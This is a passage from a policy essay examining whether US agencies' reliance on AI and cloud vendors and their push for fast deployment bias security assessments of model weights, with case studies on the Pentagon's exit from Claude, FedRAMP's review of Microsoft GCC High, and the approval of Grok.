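| Dependence also doubles the cost of refusing | 20 | 40 | 50% |

If a vendor has a 30 percent chance of inadequate protection, and the resulting loss would be 100, an agency that counts the whole loss faces an expected loss of 30. It refuses to clear the vendor if refusing would cause a loss of only 10. An agency that counts only 40 of the loss also refuses, because its expected loss is 12. But once dependence on the vendor raises the loss from refusing to 20, that agency clears the vendor. This is a bad decision for the country, which accepts an expected loss of 30 to avoid a loss of 20. The agency knows that the chance is 30 percent, but it has left out the losses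 that fall on others, such as the vendor and the allies who would face an adversary with a copy of the model.

Dependence explains only part of the rise in the agency's threshold from 10 to 50 percent. Losing a useful tool is a real cost, so if the cost of refusing doubled, an agency that counted the whole loss would be right to raise its threshold from 10 to 20 percent. The rise from 20 to 50 percent comes from the 60 that the agency leaves out of the loss.

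A high threshold can also be proper. As the two copies of o3 showed, a thief may be able to take the weights from the developer whether or not a particular agency uses the model. If refusing the vendor would prevent only 40 of the loss, even an official who cared about the whole country should use a threshold of 25 percent. To judge whether an agency was wrong to accept a large risk of theft, one therefore has to ask how much of that risk it could have removed by refusing the vendor.

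Now suppose the agency counts the whole loss and keeps the 10 percent threshold, but its assessors report an 8 percent chance when the evidence supports 30 percent. The agency again clears the vendor, but this time the estimate is wrong. If the agency's stake caused the error, the assessment is biased. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, assessors might order more tests only when the vendor's documents don't look reassuring, or they might leave systems likely to raise concerns out of scope.

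Biased risk estimates are harder to fix than bad thresholds for acceptable risk. When an official accepts a 30 percent risk, the number is on file, and an inspector or a senator with the right clearance can object that it's far too high. But if a biased assessment puts the same risk at 8 percent, the inspector or senator has nothing to object to without redoing the assessment.

Assessors often report that security is "adequate" or that the remaining risk is "acceptable" instead of giving a probability. These words combine an estimate of the risk with a threshold for accepting it. An outsider who reads that a vendor's protection is adequate can't tell whether the assessors thought a theft was unlikely or thought it was likely but tolerable. RAND's security levels would help, because an assessor could report which level a vendor has reached and let someone else decide whether that's good enough.

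### The argument in five premises

The worry about buying agencies is an argument with several steps, and people who share the worry often defend only one or two of them. In full, it goes like this:

1. The agency gains from continuing to use a vendor's product, or from starting to use it quickly.
2. A bad finding about the vendor's weight security would threaten that use.
3. People who share the agency's stake shape the finding.
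4. Stakes like this shift findings in the vendor's favor.
5. Nothing outside the agency corrects the shift.

If the first three are true, the agency has a conflict of interest. The fourth adds bias, and the fifth means the bias lasts long enough to do damage.

The claim that agencies gain from using AI is the easiest to support. CDAO said its 2025 awards showed that Pentagon buying could keep up with new technology. Warren pointed out that when the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, the only evidence of success it offered was how much its staff were using AI. But an agency can badly want AI without caring much which company supplies it. Evidence that officials' careers or budgets depend on usage, or that replacing a particular vendor takes months, would support the premise. An agency's ability to swap one model for another in an afternoon would count against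 it.

It's much less obvious that a bad finding would threaten anything. No public rule makes purchases conditional on weight security, so an agency could in principle receive an awful report and keep buying, in which case it would have little reason to soften the report. The premise that bad findings have consequences would gain support from a contract clause that stops work after one, or from a case in which one delayed a deployment. It would lose support if agencies kept using vendors with known weaknesses and nobody objected. This is awkward for reformers, because if Congress made weight security a condition of purchase, findings would matter more and agencies would have a stronger motive to soften them.

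Whether people with an interest in the purchase shape the finding depends on which offices are involved, since offices within the Pentagon can disagree about a vendor. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it reportedly found security concerns about Grok that it hadn't found with other models. Judging a particular case requires knowing who chooses the assessors, sets their scope, can edit their drafts and decides on their promotions. If the office that wants the product does all of these, interested people probably do shape the finding. This is much less likely if the assessors report to someone with no stake in the purchase and can put their disagreement on record.

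The claim that needs data is that such stakes change an agency's findings. The best test would give assessors with and without a stake the same evidence about the same vendors and compare their estimates. A weaker test would check whether an agency's findings about a vendor become more favorable after the agency signs a contract with it, even though the vendor's security hasn't improved. Unfavorable findings about a product the agency badly wanted would count against the claim. Accurate findings would too, but thefts are too rare and too often secret for anyone to measure accuracy well.

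The procurement rules and auditing standards show that regulators think stakes are dangerous enough to guard against, but they don't show how large the effect is, or whether it exists among people assessing weight security. A buyer also has a reason to be strict, since it could suffer if somebody tampers with the model or studies a stolen copy for weaknesses. And an agency that is quarreling with a vendor might have a motive to find its security worse than it is. The premise therefore needs evidence that the pull toward leniency is usually stronger than the pull toward strictness, not just that stakes matter.

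Finally, an outside reviewer such as Congress, GAO, an inspector general or a second agency might catch the problem, but it would need to see the underlying evidence, understand it, and have some way to make the agency act. Warren's year of letters suggests that an individual senator can't easily get even the contract terms, though she was asking mainly about how the military would use the models, not about the theft of weights. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a case in which an outside reviewer got an agency's lenient finding changed. Disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because the agency might ignore the reviewer.

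## Whether dependence on a vendor softens judgment

An agency depends on a vendor to the extent that losing or replacing it would be expensive or disruptive. Heavy dependence could lead an agency to judge its vendor leniently in several ways, most of which would affect what officials do about a weakness more than what assessors report about it.

To switch vendors, staff have to rebuild software around a new model, get new security approvals and learn how the new model behaves. As in the threshold calculation, this work raises the level of risk that an official will accept, even if the assessors' report stays the same. The work of switching might also discourage the agency from ordering a report at all, because if everybody knows that the agency can't leave for a year, a bad finding is mostly a liability for whoever receives it.

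Sometimes the agency has nothing better to switch to. If the leading developers all protect their weights about equally well, switching does little for security even if it is cheap, and an official can reasonably decide to stay. A lack of better options could also distort the agency's findings. Assessors who have only seen companies at around RAND's SL3 may start to call SL3 "adequate" because it's the best they can get.

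An agency also relies on the vendor for evidence. Only the vendor can show assessors its access logs, its hiring checks and every machine that stores its model weights. An agency that could easily do without the product could insist on seeing all of this, but a vendor that knows the agency needs its product can respond slowly or hand over only part of what the assessors want. The finding may then be too favorable even if everyone at the agency wants the truth. Assessors can avoid this by reporting that they couldn't tell how good the security was, but an official then has to decide what to do about the vendor.

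Officials who approved a vendor in the past also have a reason not to discover that they were wrong. Auditors would call this a self-review threat. It would mostly discourage officials from reviewing the vendor again, though it could also soften the findings of a second review if the same people did both. Making it cheaper to switch vendors wouldn't help much, because the officials would be just as embarrassed by their mistake.

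### What it took to leave Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models gives a rough measure of how much it depended on them. Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and in other large vendors' systems before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He presumably meant for classified work, since the department had also signed contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors in 2025.

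In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. It then ordered staff to remove the company's tools over six months. Republic World reported in May that staff, former officials and contractors had told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. In spoken remarks on 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and said the rest would follow by the end of the month, though the last 10 percent may well be the hardest to move. The work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier.

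Replacing a deeply embedded model therefore took roughly six months, with the department's leaders pushing hard. It's less clear how much quality the Pentagon lost. Michael told Vincent that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he was defending a policy he helps run. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email, restrictions that would also limit Claude.

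Switching vendors was difficult partly because of the Pentagon's own approval process. Newer AI suppliers said that getting onto its secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer and now took less than three months, according to Republic World. Under the old process, a department that dropped its only model might have waited more than a year for a replacement. An agency can therefore become less dependent on a vendor, without any change in the market, by approving alternatives before it needs them.

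The Pentagon dropped Claude even though it might have seemed too reliant on it in early 2026, which is decent evidence that an agency can leave a vendor it depends on. But the department left over the terms of use, in a public dispute that its leaders cared about a lot. A technical finding that too many Anthropic engineers could reach the weights would probably not have prompted the same effort. The public accounts of the migration also don't mention any assessment of Anthropic's weight security, so we can't tell from them whether years of reliance had softened one.

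### Several vendors instead of one

The Pentagon tries to limit its dependence on vendors by using many of them. Roslyn Layton, a technology researcher, argued in a 2026 Federal News Network piece on the new agreements that spreading the work reduces dependence on any one provider and lets the government swap vendors, but makes the systems harder to integrate.

But many of the Pentagon's suppliers can't replace each other. In Layton's description, SpaceX supplies connectivity, OpenAI and Google supply frontier models, Nvidia supplies computing hardware, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon supply large-scale deployment. If the Pentagon found that Microsoft's cloud wasn't secure enough for model weights, it would need space on Amazon's or Oracle's servers, and having Google's models wouldn't help. An agency that buys each layer from a different company and has no backup for any of them depends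 on every company.

Having several suppliers of the same thing helps an agency when one is worse than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing its only model would do an agency 20 units of harm, while losing one of three interchangeable models would do 3. The agency could then act, with little harm to itself, on a report that one developer is careless. Now suppose the report is that all three developers could stop a criminal gang but not a top intelligence service. To be consistent, the agency would have to drop all three, which would still do at least 20 units of harm.

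Buying from several vendors should make an agency more willing to say that one vendor is worse than the rest, but it probably has much less effect on its willingness to say that none of them is good enough. A shared weakness is realistic, because public estimates put most of the leading developers close together on RAND's scale.

It also gives assessors more to do. They must examine another company's staff, contractors and data centers for each additional closed model, so an agency with the same number of assessors will look less closely at each. With open models, assessors would not need to check for theft, but only because adversaries can download the weights too.

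### Five years of reviewing Microsoft's cloud

The best-documented case of dependence affecting a security review concerns customer data rather than model weights. ProPublica investigated how FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government information. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

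The Justice Department adopted Microsoft's GCC High first. An outside firm that Microsoft had hired evaluated the product, as FedRAMP's rules required, and then the department did its own evaluation and found it acceptable. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

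FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too challenging for the whole product, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. Months later the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happened. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing.

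Microsoft had hired the outside firms Coalfire and Kratos to assess the product. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they too could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it cooperated throughout.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of Microsoft's system. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but they still didn't have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one reviewer said. The reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside part of the system.

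By then, however, stopping was hard. Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the product had spread well beyond the Justice Department, including to defense contractors. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking the Pentagon's rules by using a product that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers, now the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. The department had won praise for its move to the cloud under her, and she would have taken the blame if hackers had broken into a product that she had approved and FedRAMP hadn't. Eric Mill, then a senior official at GSA, told ProPublica that the Justice Department had been "too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims".

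A new FedRAMP director reopened the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the many services in the package and found basic problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed known flaws. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusing authorization would affect several agencies that already used the product. FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks.

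This is about as clear an example as one could hope for of dependence changing a decision. Officials even wrote the reason down. But the reviewers didn't soften their finding. Two teams, a year apart, both concluded that they couldn't vouch for the product, and Bergin himself called the second team's words "pretty damning" when reporters read them to him. (Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback, and that it has since met the conditions.)

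The Justice Department's own assessment is more worrying. It was supposed to apply the same requirements as FedRAMP, yet it accepted what FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't verify. The two reviews offer only an imperfect comparison between assessors with and without a stake in a product, because the department made its first assessment before it depended on GCC High, when it only wanted to adopt it. The department may also have been less thorough for reasons unrelated to that stake, since GAO found around that time that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor. Inexperience is a weaker explanation by December 2023, after FedRAMP's questions had gone unanswered for three years. Rogers still stands by the evaluation, according to a statement from Microsoft, which hired her in 2025 and says her hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the authorization.

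Authorizing GCC High may have been the right decision by the end of 2024. The Justice Department thought the cloud was safer than its old data centers, and removing a product from many agencies at once is also risky. The government made its worst mistake earlier, when it let agencies deploy the product during an open-ended review. Microsoft disliked the delay, which worried its customers, but each year of delay also made GCC High harder to refuse.

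AI developers could end up in the same position if agencies deploy their models first and ask about weight security later. A new reporting duty like the one in S. 5601 would also apply to some models the military already uses. If a developer submitted incomplete information, the Pentagon would face much the same choice as FedRAMP did in 2024.

A vendor's evidence can leave out people who have access to a system. The Justice Department required that only US citizens help maintain its systems, but it learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service them. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, though it says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. An assessor who relied on an AI developer's written account of who can access its model weights could miss a similar omission.

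FedRAMP is also less able to contradict an agency now. It has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. This leaves the decision to agencies that often lack the staff to do a thorough assessment.

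### A harsh report about an indispensable company

Nine months before FedRAMP authorized GCC High, the Cyber Safety Review Board published a scathing report on Microsoft, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a Department of Homeland Security panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The report covers a breach in May and June 2023, when a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. According to the report, the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

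The group got in with a stolen signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but hadn't. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw allowed it to open business and government accounts too. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium license. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

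Microsoft's stolen signing key is the closest thing in these cases to model weights. It was a set of numbers that the company held centrally, it was valuable enough to interest a foreign state, and Microsoft still had it after the theft. Using a stolen key to log in leaves traces, but a foreign intelligence service could run stolen weights on its own computers without the developer or its customers ever noticing.

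The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website until March 2024, months after the company had admitted the error to the Board. It suggested that Microsoft consider pausing new features until it had substantially improved its security.

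The Cyber Safety Review Board knew that the government depended heavily on Microsoft, and it cited the company's importance as one reason to hold it to the highest standards. This is good evidence against the simple version of the worry, that officials won't criticize a company they need. Dependence can also make officials stricter, because they have more to lose when the company fails.

But the Board was in an unusually easy position to be strict. The intrusion was already public, and a gentle report would have had little credibility. Some of the Board's members came from outside government, and it wasn't choosing email software for any agency. It could only make recommendations, so no agency would lose access to Microsoft because of its report. It recommended, for example, that FedRAMP have a process for special reviews of authorized services after major incidents. An office that assesses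 an AI developer before any known theft, while its own department is waiting to use the model, would find it harder to be strict.

The report may also have been useful without threatening any contract. Joyce (2024), a Board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. This is a sympathetic observer's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a government that depends on a vendor can still press it to improve by embarrassing it.

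In January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, in a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the Board lost its non-government members while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone and internet companies. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) complained that the removals had significantly affected that investigation.

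The removals don't look like revenge for the Microsoft report, since they came months later and applied to every advisory committee in the department, including one that dealt with safe navigation on the Great Lakes. Still, they show that the Board's outside members had little protection. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* page presents the Board's direct path to the secretary as a strength because it helps get recommendations carried out, but an acting secretary was able to dismiss the members with a memo.

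### Studies of public bodies and contractors

Researchers have measured how governments treat public bodies and contractors that break rules unrelated to cybersecurity. These studies mostly count inspections, penalties and contracts, so they are better evidence of whether officials investigate and what action they take than of whether officials' findings are accurate.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. It covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to the university release quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015). A summary of the study, *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015), gives the size of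 the differences.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals out of compliance with clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Violators of clean air rules that received any punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
| Violators of clean air rules that received a fine | 20% less likely |
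| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Violating water utilities that faced formal enforcement | 3% less likely |

Regulators punished public power plants and hospitals almost as often as private ones but fined them much less. They were clearly willing to record violations by public facilities, since they had many on file. They may have missed others, but the leniency the study could measure came after regulators had found a violation.

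These numbers are hard to apply to AI developers, because developers are private companies, the group that regulators treated more harshly, and because the regulators weren't customers of the organizations they regulated. Teodoro and Konisky's explanation is more useful. They pointed out that a regulator can't realistically threaten to close a public body that is the only provider of an essential service, and that a fine hurts the same public that the regulator serves. The point about closure applies to any vendor that an agency can't replace, but the point about fines mostly doesn't apply to a private AI company.

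Not all research finds that public bodies are worse offenders. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, found that government-owned wastewater facilities outside the municipal systems had fewer pollution violations than private ones and, in most of their results, responded more strongly to enforcement. They measured how facilities behave, so this doesn't contradict the finding that regulators fine government-owned ones less.

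*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) is the closest study of agencies that are themselves the customer. It examines companies that whistleblowers had accused of defrauding the government. Federal agencies didn't reduce the total value of their contracts with these companies, but they replaced about 14 percent of their cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and are hard to monitor, with fixed-price contracts.

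This fits the idea that agencies can't easily leave a vendor, though some agencies may have doubted the accusations. Either way, they responded by keeping the supplier and changing the terms to protect themselves. If an AI developer guarded its weights badly, the Pentagon might also keep using its model but change the terms, for example by running it only on the government's own machines. That would leave the developer's other copies as exposed as before, as with o3 at Los Alamos. The study also began with other people's accusations, so it doesn't show whether an agency would be honest in its own assessment.

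The law review article *FCPA Sanctions* argues that some large contractors that bribe foreign officials are "too big to debar", meaning that the government depends on them too much to bar them from contracts, partly because fewer bidders would mean worse offers. Jenner & Block's *Suspension and Debarment FY 2025 by the Numbers* found that the government excludes small American firms far more often than large ones. This only weakly supports the argument, because a raw count would show the same pattern if small firms were more numerous, and the law firm itself calls sorting companies by size "more art than science".

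Agencies may also not inspect a vendor at all. GAO selected 192 companies with Pentagon manufacturing or construction contracts and checked their workplace safety records. Federal or state safety inspectors had visited only 106 of them over five years, and had cited 83 of those for violations. GAO didn't claim that its companies were typical, but a buyer would have been wrong to treat the clean records of the 86 uninspected companies as a sign of safety. The problem is probably worse for weight security, because no agency is known to inspect developers routinely.

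An outside agency may not fill the gap if it assumes the buyer has already checked. *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) found that the federal workplace safety agency oversaw defense contractors less when they had fixed-price contracts and more when they had cost-plus ones. The paper's explanation is that the Pentagon vets companies extensively before it awards a fixed-price contract, which reassures the safety agency. Bergin asked for similar deference in 2023, when he argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the Justice Department and the outside assessor had already concluded. An outside reviewer that took a Pentagon contract as proof that somebody had checked the security of a developer's model weights could easily be wrong, because none of the public purchasing rules requires that check.

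Some evidence suggests that contractors get more scrutiny. *Targets of Convenience?*, a working paper by Gillette, Polk and Stinson, found that the tax authorities gave more scrutiny to companies with larger government contracts and to those that earned a larger share of their revenue from the government. It used about 3,600 yearly observations of companies for one measure of scrutiny and about 3,200 for another. Similar tests for other regulators mostly showed the opposite, so the tax authorities may be a special case. The paper also measures how much companies depend on the government, whereas the worry about AI is that the government depends on the vendor. A company that needs its contracts has a strong reason to cooperate, but the leading AI developers have so far earned little from the Pentagon directly.

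Buying from a company can even improve its conduct. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* found that American firms underpaid their workers less after winning government contracts, and that the improvement was larger where the government could monitor them more easily. A Pentagon contract might also push an AI developer to protect its model weights better, but on this evidence the effect would be weak if the department couldn't see how the developer protects them.

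## Whether the wish to deploy quickly overrides security findings

An agency can be in a hurry to deploy without depending on any vendor. Dependence ties it to one product and usually grows once staff are using it. A deadline matters most before then and applies to every vendor the agency is considering. If a department must get a model running within a month, having five suppliers to choose from doesn't give its assessors more time, and may leave them with five companies to assess.

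Assessors facing a deadline might test for two weeks instead of ten, or leave out whatever takes longest. Checking how a developer controls its employees' access would be an obvious thing to drop, because it takes interviews and site visits. Assessors might also accept another office's approval instead of doing their own review. In all these cases the agency learns less. A deadline could also change the decision without changing the findings, if assessors finish the job and report a serious problem but an official approves the product anyway because waiting would be worse.

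A short test can mislead officials even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a vendor has a serious weakness, and testers would need six weeks on average to find it. If they have the same chance of finding it in each week they look, the probability that they still haven't found it after t weeks is e^(−t/6).

| Length of the test | Chance of finding the weakness if it exists | Chance that it exists although the testers found nothing |
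|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 86% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 63% | 14% |
| 3 weeks | 39% | 21% |

An official with the 10 percent threshold from the earlier example could clear this vendor after a clean 12-week test but not after a clean three-week test, yet the assessors might write "no serious weaknesses found" in both reports. The official can take the difference into account if the assessors state how long they tested and what they skipped. But if they leave that out because they know the department wants the vendor cleared, the finding is biased.

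### The Pentagon's 2026 targets

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent a memo on creating an "AI-first" force to the senior leaders of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). He told CDAO to arrange with vendors for the military to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release (also reported in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Meeting this target would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A vendor that spent two months on a security review before delivering a model would do badly on that criterion.

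Hegseth also told CDAO to measure how fast its main projects deployed AI and to report the results monthly. It would rank a second group of projects "by speed and impact". Whether an effort kept its funding would depend mostly on its usage and its effect on missions. The public part of the memo sets no comparable measure of security.

Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to authorizations to operate, testing and certification, among other things, along with "other policies" that slow fielding. He may have meant that officials should remove whatever delays authorizations and tests, or that the authorizations and tests are themselves the blockers. He was clearer about risk in general, which he wanted officials to approach "as if we were at war". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually refers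 to whether a model does what people intend, so he was putting speed ahead of preventing one kind of model failure, and the sentence doesn't mention theft.

The memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the Pentagon itself required vendors to pass a weight-security assessment, the board could presumably waive that requirement, but it couldn't waive the reporting duty in S. 5601 if Congress passed the bill.

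Michael, the technology chief, was assigned to set up the board and receives the monthly reports on how fast AI is spreading. CDAO now sits under him too. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said this had "freed us up to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). So the official who tracks the spread of AI also has a lot of influence over which checks can slow it down.

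Hegseth's language may matter as much as the formal rules. In a speech about the strategy, he said "Speed wins; speed dominates" and spoke of eliminating naysayers, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An assessor who finds a problem could reasonably wonder whether he will be seen as a naysayer. Some managers have gone further than the memo. One official told Vincent that his staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to him.

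The 30-day target will probably harm tests of models more than checks on weight security. Testers have to repeat much of their work for each new model because its behavior changes, but a developer's data centers, staff and access rules mostly stay the same between releases. After examining these once, an agency could keep its results up to date without delaying every new model. The target doesn't prevent that work, but nobody gets credit for it. Frequent model updates do add a risk, because each time someone moves new weights onto classified networks, the weights could be stolen or altered.

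### Less than three months instead of 18

According to Republic World, newer suppliers said that getting onto classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, and that the change dates from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026. The sudden need for replacements may therefore have sped up access as much as Hegseth's targets did.

It's unclear what the suppliers were timing. A startup new to classified work has far more to arrange than Amazon or Microsoft. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* noted, in reference to the May agreements, that both companies had long worked in classified environments. An agreement to deploy a model is also different from a working deployment.

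Cutting a review from 18 months to three need not remove most of the scrutiny, because a long review may include little actual examination. FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on GCC High over about three and a half years, which is only 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. They spent much of the remaining time waiting for Microsoft's diagrams. A well-organized team with a cooperative vendor could do as much work in a month.

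Some of the waiting has little to do with testing. Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, planned a new kind of contract to speed up security clearances for startups. If the background checks stay as thorough and applicants just spend less time in a queue, security doesn't suffer. Nor does it suffer when an office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating identical tests, provided the first office did them properly.

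The Pentagon has also kept some checks while speeding up software development. In September 2026, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued an instruction on developing software quickly with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that Pentagon components must verify that they have sufficiently reduced an AI tool's risks before deploying it. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical functions. These rules are sensible for the department's own software, but they don't require anyone to check how an AI company protects its weights.

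The "paperwork" reply is probably right about much of the old delay, but some paperwork reveals security problems. FedRAMP's reviewers learned that they couldn't assess GCC High because diagrams were missing, and an assessor should have learned about the engineers in China from Microsoft's written security plan. Cutting a document to save three weeks may remove the only place where a problem would have shown up.

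Fast reviews also need skilled staff. CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical employees in 2025, DefenseScoop reported. A smaller staff with tighter deadlines has to leave something out, though the departures don't show whether anyone examined AI vendors badly in 2026. Nor does the reported fall from 18 months to three show whether the faster process is worse. Judging that would require knowing how many hours assessors now spend on a company, which tests they skip, and how many unresolved problems officials accept.

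### The warnings about Grok

Grok is the best public example of officials going ahead with a model after assessors had warned about it. Most of the account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of 27 February 2026 that relied heavily on unnamed sources. Other outlets and Senator Warren have since repeated that account.

CDAO did not use Grok under President Biden. Dnes.bg's *Grok на Мъск ще бъде използван от Пентагона въпреки опасенията за безопасността*, a Bulgarian summary of the *Journal*'s findings, attributes this to training data that was hard to trace, failure to meet federal standards for responsible AI, and weak safeguards. In a classified 2024 review, the NSA judged Grok a higher security risk than Anthropic's Claude, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*.

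In the summer of 2025, GSA leaders allegedly rushed staff to make Grok available to federal agencies, then abruptly dropped it after the chatbot praised Hitler in public. Belanger (2025), in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*, attributed this account to emails and insiders that WIRED had consulted. GSA was still reviewing xAI's technology while it signed deals with Anthropic and others, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*.

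GSA leaders then told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's purchasing schedule "ASAP", according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, which summarizes another WIRED report. The reversal followed internal reviews, according to the same summary. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that the government approved Grok for every agency in September 2025, though critics said it lacked proper safety testing. The price was $0.42 per agency for 18 months. GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP, which suggests that the version on offer hadn't been through that review yet.

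GSA was more careful about running Grok on its own platform than about offering it to other agencies, which fits the idea that assessors are stricter when they would bear the consequences themselves. After making Grok available to other agencies, GSA kept it off USAi, its platform where federal employees can try different AI models, because internal safety testing was still under way, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. In early 2026 the USAi website showed xAI's logo, which staff had reportedly been ordered to add, but no xAI model.

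GSA officials came to see Grok as too ready to agree with its users and easy to manipulate or corrupt with bad data. Dnes.bg reported that Ed Forst, the head of GSA, took concerns about its safety to the White House before the Pentagon reached its classified-use agreement with xAI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called a senior xAI executive, who said the company was working on the problems. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA procurement official who had joined the government through DOGE, said the government's version of Grok was separate from the public one, which reportedly satisfied Wiles.

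Gruenbaum told the *Journal* that GSA took AI safety seriously, evaluated leading models rigorously and had followed its established procedures with xAI. Musk and xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

The separate platform he described could keep officials' conversations apart from those on the public Grok service, more than 370,000 of which had turned up in search engines in August 2025. It could also leave out the image tools that had caused a scandal. But if both versions run the same weights, as with o3 at Los Alamos, separating them doesn't make the model any harder to manipulate.

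The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos warning about Grok's safety. He later stepped down, partly because he thought safety and governance had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI, according to the *Journal* report quoted in Warren (2026). His office was part of CDAO and served as the department's main technical adviser on responsible AI, according to a PRECISE Industry Day biography.

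### The agreement for classified systems

In January 2026 Hegseth announced at Musk's SpaceX that Grok would run on both classified and unclassified military networks. The following month xAI signed an agreement for classified use, a defense official told Axios. The agreement covered systems the military uses for sensitive intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Anews' *Pentagon, Musk’s xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Claude had been the only AI model on those systems. Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be technically complex, and it wasn't clear whether Grok could fully replace it.

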